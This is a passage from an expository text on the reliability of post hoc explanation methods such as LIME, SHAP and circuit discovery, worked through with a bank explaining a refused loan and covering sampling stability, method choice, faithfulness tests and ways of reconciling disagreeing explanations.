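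*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) introduces BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which attach a credible interval to every attribution. The user chooses an interval width and a probability, such as 0.04 at 95%, and the method uses a small initial sample to estimate how many more samples it needs to reach that width. These intervals help if the letter quotes the sizes of attributions, but the ranking matters more if the letter lists only the main reasons.

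*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) tests the ranking directly. Its check on an existing explanation starts at the top of the list and tests whether each feature really scores higher than those below it. The check stops at the first comparison that chance could explain, and the positions above that point count as verified. The paper also gives procedures that keep sampling until the top *k* features are correct with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A near-tie at the boundary can require a very large number of samples. *SHAP@k* (2023) looks for an approximately correct top-*k* set, which can include a feature that misses the true top *k* by a tiny margin. For a letter that gives the main reasons for a refusal, these ranking rules suit the bank's needs better than a limit on the overall error.

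A more recent proposal, FISCAR, reduces each explanation to one number. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, add the features back in order of importance and, at each step, record how far the model's output is from its final value. The score is the sum of these squared distances. They ran LIME and SHAP 100 times on each case and took the interval containing 95% of the scores. The interval was wider on average when they made the explanations noisier by giving LIME 10% of the background data instead of all of it, or having SHAP sample 20% of the subsets instead of 80%.

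This shows that the score responds to noise, but not how many samples are enough. Two different rankings can also have the same score, so a narrow interval does not prove that the reasons were stable.

### What more samples cannot fix

As the number of samples grows, a method's result converges on the quantity the method is designed to estimate. For LIME, this is the straight-line formula that best fits the model within the chosen neighbourhood, even if the model curves sharply there. Slack and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the coefficients, which shrinks towards zero with more samples, from the error of fitting a line to a curve, which remains. In the earlier example from Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, SHAP gives debt 0.30 whether repaying 1,000 euros would lower the risk or raise it, so more samples would bring the estimate closer to 0.30 without showing which effect repayment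 would have.

Making explanations more stable can even make this second error worse. A wider neighbourhood in LIME usually gives steadier coefficients, because the imaginary applicants influence the formula more evenly. But the formula then describes how the model treats people less like the real applicant. A bank that adjusted the width until its explanations passed a stability threshold would also be changing what they explain.

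Convergence may also reflect only part of the randomness. Tang and colleagues distinguish the random choice of background data from the shortcuts that speed up the calculation. Covert and Lee's rule measures the noise from sampling subsets while the background data stay fixed. If the bank uses 100 past applicants as background and their estimated risks have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average risk that SHAP starts from has a standard error of 0.03, more than seven times the 0.004 that the stopping rule required in the example above. To see this error, the bank also has to draw new background data when it reruns the method.

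Fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws, removes none of these errors. With the same seed, LIME draws the same random numbers every time, so repeated runs are identical and any measure of rerun stability is perfect. Suppose 1,000 refused applicants each have the 0.02 gap from the worked example, and the bank uses 100 samples. On average, about 160 of the explanations would put the two features in the wrong order, whether or not the seed is fixed. With a fixed seed, those applicants would get the same wrong order every time they ask. If every applicant gets the same seed, their errors may be related, so the number of wrong explanations could be much higher or lower than 160.

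A recorded seed is still useful because an auditor can use it to reproduce the letter exactly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting the seed with the number of samples, an estimate of the variance and, where feasible, evidence of convergence. To test stability, the bank should vary the seed and record each one it uses.

### Rerunning explanations of language models

Researchers who study the inside of language models have encountered the same problem. They often treat the model as a network of components joined by edges and look for a circuit, a small set of edges responsible for a task such as making a verb agree with its subject. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates how much the output would change if an edge carried the signal from a different prompt. It averages these estimates over many prompts and keeps the edges with the highest averages. A variant, EAP-IG,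 uses Integrated Gradients for the estimate.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three tasks and three small language models. The average overlap between circuits (edges in both divided by edges in either) was 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

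Part of this comes from the cut-off for including edges in the circuit. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean, and for EAP's approximation the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Even when the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to a tenth of the mean. An error of that size is tolerable for one edge, but when many edges score close to the cut-off, small errors determine which of them are included.

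Settings sometimes had an even larger effect than data. On a task about comparing years, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges for a Llama model with one billion parameters. The circuits failed to match the full model's answer about equally often (19% and 20% of the time), but they shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086). The two circuits therefore fail the second check, and new samples would not fix this. On the other two tasks, this model's circuits gave a different answer from the full model in 69% to 82% of cases, so they were poor explanations anyway and their instability matters less.

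*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that a better estimator can reduce the noise. EAP-IG weights every step between the two prompts equally, while the paper's method, CEAP, weights each step by how much the edge's signal changed during it. Across four resampled datasets of 1,000 prompts each, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

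Rephrasing the prompts, however, changed the circuits found for verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. If so, averaging over more prompts would give a precise estimate of a mixture of those circuits.

Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, found a fairly high overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased prompts. The results may be compatible, since Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

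A method with no visible randomness can still give arbitrary results. ACDC, another circuit-finding method, removes edges one at a time and is usually considered deterministic. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which ACDC visited components within each layer produced substantially different circuits. Rerunning the software with the default order would not have revealed this.

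A method can produce a stable result even when its parts change between runs. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which are added to a model's internal signals to reduce toxic or flattering answers. With newly drawn examples, the circuits' edges overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77, but the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 is identical). This is reassuring if the goal is only to steer the model, though the comparison covers just two draws. Naming the responsible edges requires the edges themselves to be stable.

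With enough computation, the noise from random draws can nearly disappear. *Certified Circuits* (2026) combines results from 1,000 random deletions in each run. Over 40 seeds, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. But these were circuits for classifying images, and the test changed only the seed, so the result may not carry over to language models or to new data.

Sparse autoencoders are harder to stabilise by rerunning. These are networks trained to break a language model's internal signals into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. A rerun means training a new autoencoder, and a new seed changes how it develops. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B with only the seed changed. Each had a dictionary of about 131,000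 features, and only 30% were shared.

Larger dictionaries tend to have a smaller share of features that match across seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The number of matches still rose, from 470 to 17,856, so the larger dictionaries found more reproducible features along with many more unreproducible ones. These percentages can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the models and matching rules differ.

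The matching rule can also make two autoencoders look more different than they are. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs features one to one and, for its strictest measure, requires a cosine similarity above 0.7. Suppose two autoencoders each describe the same three-dimensional space with three perpendicular directions. One set can be rotated so that none of its directions has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other. Under this rule, the autoencoders would share no features, even though they cover the same space.

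In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that reappeared across autoencoders trained from different random seeds carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's signals and predict its output. Features that did not reappear had little effect individually, but they reflected low-dimensional spaces that different autoencoders divided up in different ways. A researcher who names a single feature as the reason for an output should therefore check that it reappears in an independently trained autoencoder. If it does not, the space it belongs to may still be reproducible, and a claim about that space would be easier to defend.

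## How should a replacement method be chosen?

If an explanation still fails the bank's threshold after the bank has checked the settings and drawn enough samples, the bank needs another explanation method. LIME and SHAP measure different things, so the bank should not swap one for the other just to get a better score.

### Matching the method to the question

A simple model might add 0.02 to the estimated risk for every 1,000 euros of debt and subtract 0.03 for every 1,000 euros of savings. For an applicant who owes 10,000 euros and has 2,000 in savings, the gradient is 0.02 for debt and −0.03 for savings, so savings rank first. Gradient × Input multiplies these numbers by the applicant's debt and savings in thousands of euros, which gives 0.20 for debt and −0.06 for savings, so debt ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of the next 1,000 euros,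 while Gradient × Input compares the applicant with someone who has no debt and no savings.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods differ in this way. Each one fits a linear formula to the model around the case:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

Here *f* is the model, *G* the set of linear formulas, *x*₀ the applicant and ξ a random change to the applicant's figures. The distribution *Z* of these changes is the neighbourhood, and ℓ is the penalty when the formula and the model don't match. The methods use three kinds of change:

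- Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a variant of LIME) add small random amounts to the features.
- Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input scale all the features towards zero together.
- KernelSHAP, standard LIME and Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, switch features on and off.

The version of LIME in the loan example adds random amounts, so it works like C-LIME.

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation of this kind fits everywhere unless the model is linear. Let *d* be the worst error of the best single linear formula over all possible inputs. Even an explanation that fits one neighbourhood perfectly has an error of at least *d* in another. This follows almost directly from the definition of *d*, and the second neighbourhood may be far from the applicant, so the theorem doesn't show that a particular explanation is poor. But it implies that nobody can identify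 the best method without first specifying which changes to the input matter.

Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method with a check called model recovery, which requires the explanation of a linear model to return the model's weights. They tested this with a linear regression that predicted countries' life expectancy. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad returned the weights, while Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend methods that add random amounts to features when the features are continuous, and methods that switch features on and off when they are yes-or-no. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for other discrete features, such as a count of late payments.

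The check is useful for finding out what a method computes, but failing it is not always a fault. In the simple loan model, 0.20 is the right number for anyone who wants to compare the applicant with a person who has no debt. For the refusal letter, the choice depends on what the applicant needs to know:

| Question | Quantity needed | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Would slightly less debt have lowered the risk? | Effect of a small change | Plain gradient, C-LIME or a new run of the model |
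| Why is this risk higher than that of approved applicants? | Contribution relative to approved applicants | SHAP with approved applicants as the background |
| What would have led to approval? | A similar application with the other outcome | Counterfactual explanation |

In practice, one method can replace another if the same sentence in the letter would be true of both results.

Switching methods also cannot replace the developer's guarantee about the model, which Günther and colleagues say an explanation needs in order to be informative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the same argument and questions whether current methods for explaining single cases are appropriate under the EU's AI Act.

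### Screening the candidates

Before comparing scores, the bank should put each candidate through the random-weights test that XRAI failed in the X-ray study. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

The bank should reject a method that fails the test, but passing does little to show that a method's explanations are correct. A program that calculated SHAP values correctly and then reversed every sign would pass, because its output would change just as much as SHAP's.

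Deletion tests check whether the model uses the features that an explanation ranks highest. The tester removes those features, usually by replacing them with zero or an average, and records how much the output changes. But removal can produce inputs unlike any in the training data. If the bank replaces a 20-year-old's length of employment with the average of 12 years, it creates an impossible applicant, and the model's output for that applicant may be uninformative.

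Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* describes an attempt to fix this called remove and retrain. Researchers delete the highest-ranked features from the data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy it loses. Tan notes that the result may not apply to the original model. Suppose income and savings carry nearly the same information and the original model relied entirely on income. A model retrained without income could use savings instead and lose almost no accuracy, so researchers would wrongly conclude that income was unimportant to the original model. The result also describes a whole dataset, so the bank cannot use it to check one letter.

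Tan's own test checks whether the parts of an image that affect the prediction also affect the explanation. It hides random parts of the image 5,000 times and records how much the prediction and the explanation change each time. The score is the rank correlation between each part's importance to the prediction and its importance to the explanation. A constant explanation would score close to zero, since hiding parts of the image never changes it. However, the reversed version of SHAP would again score the same as SHAP, because reversing the signs in two explanations leaves their rank correlation unchanged. A deletion test that ranks features by size and ignores the direction of the change would also miss the reversal. This matters for the letter, where the sign determines whether debt counted for or against the applicant.

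Models with known behaviour can expose such errors. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes two collections of tests. XAI-Units contains generated models whose workings are known, and it resembles software unit tests. XAI-Bench uses synthetic data, which are less conclusive if a model must first be trained on them, because researchers know how the data were generated but not exactly what the model learned.

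The bank could write a small test model by hand, in which debt raises the risk only when income is below 20,000 euros and no other feature matters. An explanation that gave postcode any credit would be wrong, unless the method deliberately shares credit between correlated features. A method needs to pass this test, but passing isn't enough, because the bank's real model may combine features in ways the test doesn't cover.

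### Letting software choose

*Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) points out that published comparisons of methods may not apply to the bank's data and model. It presents AutoXAI, a tool that runs the comparison on the user's model. The user picks a question from a list, such as "Why this prediction?", and a type of explanation. AutoXAI keeps the methods and measures that fit these choices, then tries different settings for each method. It scores the explanations, combines the scores using weights the user has chosen, and uses the result to look for better settings.

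Cugny and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to check a model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten facts about each patient. The explanations should be faithful because the stakes are high, stable under small changes because blood measurements are noisy, and short because the doctor has little time. AutoXAI could compare LIME and KernelSHAP on these three properties. Cugny and colleagues note that improving one property can affect another. *PnPXAI* (2025) presents a later tool that tunes settings using measures of the same three properties and leaves out criteria that require human judgement.

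Automatic tuning makes the scores harder to interpret. The software may select a wider neighbourhood because it can make LIME steadier, even if it also changes what LIME explains. A high score is also weaker evidence of quality if the software searched for settings that would produce it.

*A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach* chooses between methods without tuning them. Its procedure has five steps:

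1. The user filters a list of 113 post hoc methods with public code by features such as data type, kind of model and form of output.
2. The user scores the remaining candidates on several criteria, with results from benchmarks, experiments or surveys.
3. The user weights the criteria by rating each from 1 to 10, by comparing them in pairs, or by using a formula called CRITIC.
4. Ten formulas rank the candidates. Each gives a candidate one point for every rival it beats, and the tool adds up the points.
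5. The tool changes the weights and repeats the ranking to see whether the winner stays the same.

The paper applies this to three cases:

| Use case | Points with the original weights | First places after changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful images | LIME 20, SHAP 10, Grad-CAM 0 | LIME 98.5% |
| Diabetes risk | Tree SHAP 19, Kernel SHAP 6, LIME 5 | Tree SHAP 94.3% |
| Loan applicants (German Credit) | SHAP 29, LIME 20, SmoothGrad 9, Integrated Gradients 2 | LIME 81.5%, SHAP 15% |

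Grad-CAM produces heatmaps for image networks, and Tree SHAP is a fast version of SHAP for models made of decision trees.

In the first case, the scores came from 70 people aged 18 to 22, who rated the explanations on understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness, informativeness and satisfaction. None of these criteria measures faithfulness. LIME's 98.5% therefore shows that participants liked its explanations best under almost any weighting of their opinions, but the explanations could still have been wrong about the model.

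For diabetes, the weights were set with CRITIC, which gives a criterion more weight if the candidates' scores on it vary widely and do not follow their scores on other criteria. If all candidates score the same on a criterion, its weight is zero. If three methods were equally unfaithful, the ranking would therefore ignore faithfulness and still put one of them first.

The loan case shows a problem with the sensitivity test. The tool adds the same amount, between −0.4 and 0.4, to every weight and rescales the results to sum to one. With 23 criteria, the average weight is only 0.043, so large shifts almost erase the original differences. A shift of 0.4 leaves every weight between 0.041 and 0.050, and a shift of −0.4 makes the three criteria that originally counted most count least. For the two smallest shifts, SHAP still came first in 18 of 20 calculations. The paper concludes that LIME is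 the more robust choice, but LIME's lead comes mostly from weights that are nearly equal or reverse the user's priorities. A bank with good grounds for its original weights would have little reason to switch to LIME.

A ranking that holds under any weights still depends on the scores and the choice of criteria. A method that leads on every criterion will always win, even if none of them is relevant. Good scores on some criteria can also hide a serious failure on another. Suppose a constant explanation scores 0 for faithfulness and 1 on four other criteria, such as speed and stability, while SHAP scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.6 on each of the others. With equal weights, the constant explanation wins by 0.80 to 0.66. It stays ahead until the weight on faithfulness reaches about 0.31. The bank can avoid this by first setting a minimum score for faithfulness, then applying weights only to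 the methods that reach it.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Setting that minimum requires a measure of faithfulness. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares the available measures on tabular classification problems and finds that they disagree, leaving users unsure which explanation is the most faithful.

Han and colleagues show that how features are changed can determine which explanation method does best. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network for life expectancy, then changed the features that each method had ranked as least important. If a method ranks features well, changing these should barely affect the output. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. They found the same pattern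 when they changed the most important features and when they used other datasets and models.

In the simple loan model, each replacement test supports the explanation method that uses the same kind of change. Setting debt to zero changes the estimated risk by 0.20, while setting savings to zero changes it by 0.06, which supports the ranking from Gradient × Input. Changing each figure by 1,000 euros changes the risk by 0.02 for debt and 0.03 for savings, which supports the ranking from the plain gradient.

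An analyst can make a preferred method score best by choosing the test. The bank should therefore choose a test that matches the question before it sees any scores. If the letter compares the applicant with approved applicants, the test should replace the applicant's figures with those of approved applicants, not with zero.

### Sending hard cases to a costlier method

A bank with a large model and many applicants may not want to run its most thorough method on every refusal. In *Selective Explanations* (2024), Paes, Wei and Calmon instead train a fast model to predict attributions, detect the cases in which its explanations are likely to be poor, and improve those with a slower calculation. The user decides what share of cases gets the slower calculation.

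Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, decide whether and how to explain each case before generating any explanation. They use epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to a lack of relevant training data. In a random forest, it is the variance between the predictions of the individual trees. A case with uncertainty below a threshold gets an explanation that takes little computation, while a case above it gets one that takes more, or no explanation.

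When uncertain cases get no explanation, the cost relative to explaining everything is

$$q=\frac{m}{d}+(1-\nu)$$

where *m* is the number of model runs needed to estimate uncertainty, *d* the number needed for an explanation, and ν the share of cases left out. With 50 runs for uncertainty, 5,000 for LIME and half the cases left out, *q* is 0.51, so the bank saves 49% of the computation.

To test whether uncertainty identifies unstable explanations, Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to the inputs of random forests and recalculated the SHAP values. They called an explanation stable if roughly 85% or more of the feature pairs kept their order. The first column of figures follows from the results they report:

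| Dataset | Stable among all cases | Stable among the half with the lowest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% |

The rule works well on the beans and rice data, but about a quarter of the explanations it selected on the wine data were still unstable. For LIME with a neural network on the wine data, leaving out the most uncertain half even lowered average stability slightly, from 0.747 to 0.725. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty separates good and bad cases poorly on some datasets and that users have to set the threshold for each one.

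The figures in the table may also be too favourable. They combine results from ten noise levels, and uncertainty was measured after the noise was added, so the rule may partly have detected which inputs had received the most noise. In a separate test where uncertainty was measured before the noise was added, the most uncertain cases still had the least stable explanations.

Mikriukov and colleagues tested only leaving out uncertain cases. They did not check whether a method that uses more computation would improve the explanations for those cases. That seems doubtful, because they explained the random forests with Tree SHAP, which has no sampling noise. The instability came from how the model responded to small changes in the input, so more computation would not remove it. For the refused loan, routing would save little computation anyway, since exact SHAP needs only 128 subsets of features.

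### An order of trial for the refused loan

The bank could choose its methods in advance through the following steps:

1. It writes the sentence that the letter will contain: "Compared with applicants we approved, these three facts did most to raise your estimated risk." This rules out plain gradients and the loan version of LIME, which describe small changes, as well as counterfactual explanations.
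2. It selects two methods that can support the sentence. One is exact SHAP with approved applicants as the background. The other replaces one feature at a time with approved applicants' figures and records how much the risk falls.
3. It screens both methods with random weights and hand-written models. For a linear model, both should return the feature's weight multiplied by the gap between the applicant's figure and the approved average.
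4. It tries both on several hundred past refusals and fixes their order. Suppose SHAP comes first.
5. For each new refusal, it allows three attempts: SHAP, SHAP again with a larger background sample, and the one-at-a-time method.

The bank accepts an explanation only if replacing the three named features with approved applicants' figures lowers the applicant's risk by at least 80% of the gap between that risk and the approved average. The applicant's risk is 0.80. If the approved average is 0.15, the gap is 0.65, so the risk has to fall by at least 0.52, to 0.28 or lower.

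SHAP selects debt, credit history and income. Replacing them lowers the risk to 0.35, which closes 69% of the gap, so the explanation fails. Running SHAP with a larger background sample gives the same three features. The one-at-a-time method selects debt, credit history and savings. Replacing these lowers the risk to 0.24, which closes 86% of the gap, so the bank can use this explanation.

The bank could instead try all 35 sets of three features and name the set that closes most of the gap. But it would then have used the test to choose the explanation, so the test could no longer serve as a separate check on that explanation.

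The limit of three attempts matters because each extra method gives a poor explanation another chance to pass by luck. The bank should try the methods in the same order for every applicant, so that staff cannot start with whichever one gives the most convenient reason. If more than, say, 5% of refusals need the third attempt, the bank should review its use of SHAP instead of adding a fourth method. When all three attempts fail for an applicant, the bank stops searching and has to decide what it can honestly report.

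## What can be reported when no method passes?

When all three attempts to explain a refusal fail, the bank can combine the explanations, report only what they have in common, compare the applicant with a narrower group, change the model, or withhold the explanation. Some of these options remove the disagreement between the explanations, while others hide it from the applicant.

### Averaging the explanations

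*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) ranks the features under each method and averages the ranks. For the refused loan, debt and credit history both average 1.5, and income and savings both average 3.5. The averages are tied exactly where the two methods disagreed, so they don't help the bank decide which reason to name first.

Averaging can do more harm when signs conflict. Suppose that, after rescaling, method A gives debt +0.40, credit history +0.20 and income +0.10, while method B gives −0.30, +0.20 and +0.10. Debt has the largest attribution under both methods, but with opposite signs. The result depends on what the bank averages:

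| What the bank averages | Debt | Credit history | Income | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed values | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | History, income, debt |
| Ranks by size | 1 | 2 | 3 | Debt, history, income |
| Ranks by signed value | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | History, debt, income |

All three averages hide the conflict. The first almost removes debt from the explanation, and the second ranks debt first without showing that it lowered the risk under method B.

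Averaging explanations makes sense when they are noisy estimates of the same quantity, such as the results of repeated SHAP runs with the same settings. But LIME and SHAP estimate different quantities, so an average of their results is not a meaningful estimate of either.

AGREE also gives more weight to methods that agree with the others. In one version, two methods count as agreeing if the cases with the most similar explanations under one also have similar explanations under the other. This weighting favours the majority, even if the majority share an error and the outlier is right. The published formula seems to contain a mistake, because its weights cancel out and leave a plain average. The reported results differ from those of plain averaging, so the software presumably calculates something else.

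Pirie and colleagues had no correct explanations to compare with, so they tested the combined explanations indirectly, by using them to weight the features in a simple predictor that looks up the five most similar cases. For explanations of single cases, this version of AGREE matched or beat plain averaging on seven of eight datasets. However, on six of the eight, the predictor did at least as well when it ignored the explanations and weighted all features equally. Explanations also score better on this test when they emphasize features that help predict the outcome, which may not be the features the original model used.

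In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues combined ten attribution methods for image classifiers with several voting rules. They hid the 20 highest-ranked patches of each image and measured how well the network still classified the image, so a lower score is better. On a large collection of photographs, the best single method scored 0.34, a simple average scored 0.37, and a vote that awards points by position scored 0.35.

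Voting theory assumes that every ranking is a noisy copy of one correct ranking, with large errors rarer than small ones. When Xu and colleagues kept only explanations that fitted this pattern, the vote's score improved to 0.31. On another measure, based on how often predictions changed, the best single method still did better than the filtered vote (0.34 against 0.37). The filter measures each explanation's error against the combined ranking, because the correct one is unknown. An average may still protect a bank that does not know which single method is best.

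Another approach is to choose the weights that maximise a score. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that constructed new attributions to improve stability or pairwise rank agreement. But if the bank maximised stability alone and the constant procedure was one of the candidates, that procedure would get all the weight.

### Reporting only what the explanations share

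The bank can instead report only the statements that every method supports. For the refused loan, both methods rank debt and credit history above income and savings, and those four above employment, age and postcode. The methods differ on the order of debt and credit history and on the order of income and savings, so the bank reports no order within either pair. Mathematicians call a ranking with such gaps a partial order.

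The letter can then name debt and credit history as the two main reasons without saying which mattered more. This reports the disagreement honestly and may be all the applicant needs.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021), by Gabriel Laberge and other researchers, applies the same idea to the Rashomon set *R*, the models that predict about equally well. Debt ranks above income only if its attribution is larger in every one of these models:

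$$\min_{f\in R}\bigl(|\phi_{\text{debt}}(f)|-|\phi_{\text{income}}(f)|\bigr)>0$$

Two features stay unranked if even one good model reverses their order. This precaution is sensible when a claim should not depend on the choice of model. But a ranking that fails this test may still be true of the model used to refuse the applicant.

Adding methods or models can only remove statements. Suppose each method ranks debt above income in 90% of cases, independently of the others. With two methods, both would do so in 81% of cases. All five would do so in 59% with five methods, and all ten in 35% with ten. The bank should exclude methods that fail the random-weights test, because a method that ignores the model could otherwise remove a true statement.

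Whether this approach reports the disagreement or conceals it depends on what the bank says about the omissions. *Why do explanations fail?* describes a 2022 method by Roy and colleagues as hiding disagreements. But Pirie and colleagues say the method colours a leading feature green if LIME and SHAP give it the same sign and red if they do not, which would leave the conflict visible. A refusal letter would have to state the conflict in words, such as "Our methods did not agree on the effect of your savings."

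### Splitting the applicants into groups

Some disagreements disappear when the bank compares the applicant with a narrower group. To see why, write the model as a sum of separate parts:

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

The first sum contains the effect of each feature by itself. The later terms are interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, show that three common methods treat interactions differently:

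- Partial dependence, which averages the model's output over all the other features, leaves interactions out.
- SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved.
- Permutation importance, which replaces a feature with values from other cases, gives every feature involved the whole interaction.

Suppose debt raises the estimated risk by 0.02 for every 1,000 euros above the average if the applicant has a poor credit history, and lowers it by the same amount if the history is good. Half of all applicants have a poor history, and debt is unrelated to history. For an applicant with a poor history who owes 10,000 euros more than average, debt receives these attributions:

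| Method | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants who have a poor history |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0.20 |
| SHAP | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Permutation importance | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Within the group, the effect of debt no longer varies with credit history, so the methods agree. But SHAP's attribution for credit history falls from 0.10 to zero, because everyone in the group has the same history. The explanation now compares the applicant only with people who share that history. The letter has to state this, or the applicant will not learn that credit history mattered.

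Laberge and colleagues find the groups with a decision tree they call an FD-Tree. At each step, they try many ways of splitting the data by one feature and keep the split that reduces interactions most. They tested the method on six datasets with random forests and gradient-boosted trees, both of which combine many decision trees.

Narrow groups can make explanations look more similar than they are. Predictions vary less within a narrow group, so the attributions and the differences between them both shrink. Even random splits reduced disagreement for this reason. FD-Trees reduced it more than random splits or ordinary decision trees did, even though the ordinary trees produced the smallest attributions, so smaller attributions don't fully explain the improvement.

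In a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second and SHAP ranked it fourth, while partial dependence gave it no importance. Working days mainly change when people cycle, so the feature acts through an interaction with the time of day. Every FD-Tree for these data first split working days from other days.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to disagreement caused by dependence between features. As in the earlier example with income and savings, attributions can depend on whether a method fills in a missing feature from the known ones or independently of them. Among people with nearly equal incomes, knowing someone's savings adds little information about their income, so the two ways of filling it in give similar results.

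On the bicycle data, one split left 26% to 42% of the disagreement from interactions and 21% to 37% of the disagreement from dependence. Up to three levels of splits, which give at most eight groups, left 3% to 6% of the disagreement from interactions and 2% to 16% of the disagreement from dependence. These percentages are relative to the undivided data, not to random splits, so smaller attributions may explain part of the drop. They also measure differences in value, and two methods with similar values can still rank two close features differently.

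Splitting does resolve some disagreements, but it has several costs:

- Someone has to understand the groups as well as a separate explanation for each. Laberge and colleagues acknowledge this extra mental effort.
- If an effect changes gradually, the procedure may need many groups.
- Two applicants on either side of a dividing line can get different explanations although the model treats them almost alike. This lowers input stability.

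Splitting also won't necessarily make LIME and SHAP agree, because they define importance differently even when features do not interact.

### Changing the model

The bank could also train a model whose explanations agree. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained neural networks both to predict accurately and to produce similar attributions under plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much agreement counts relative to accuracy.

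On California housing data, with the setting at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The networks were still more accurate than logistic regression on all three datasets in the study, each of which had only six or seven features.

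The networks also became more linear, but this does not fully explain the result. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made other networks similarly linear by penalising large weights, the explanations agreed little more than before. Even in the perfectly linear loan model from the previous section, plain gradients and Gradient × Input ranked the features differently.

To check whether the explanations had become uninformative, the researchers added random features that could not help with prediction. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these in its top five features in 11.8% of cases for ordinary networks and 9.1% for networks trained so that their explanations agree. The explanations could therefore still distinguish useful features from useless ones. The test did not measure whether the explanations ranked the useful features correctly, and nobody has tested whether people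 make better judgements with these networks.

*Why do explanations fail?* calls this approach paradoxical because people use explanation methods to learn about a model, and here they change the model to suit the methods. This seems less troubling if the bank can choose its model and the new one is nearly as accurate. But agreement produced by training is weaker evidence that the explanations are correct. Explanations of the new model also don't apply to a refusal by the old one, so the bank would have to reconsider the application.

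A more direct solution is to use an inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a sum of separate effects for each feature. With a sum, the bank can read each feature's contribution from the model itself, without a post hoc method. The bank still has to choose a reference to measure contributions against, but each contribution then has only one value, so this response resolves disagreement between methods more completely than any of the others.

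The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge the case for them but note that some critics think the loss of accuracy may be too high. On small tabular datasets, the bank can measure the loss by training both kinds of model. If the difference is a fraction of a percentage point, it is hard to justify keeping a model that the bank cannot explain. Laberge and colleagues also cite hybrid systems in which simple rules replace a complex model for some cases without reducing overall performance. With such a system, the bank could use rules for the clear applications and send only the rest to the complex model.

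### Withholding the explanation

Abstention means giving no explanation when none is good enough. When an explanation scores too low, the system from Stradiotti and colleagues withholds both the explanation and the prediction, and leaves the case to a person. For a lender, this is better than withholding only the explanation, which would leave a refused applicant without a reason.

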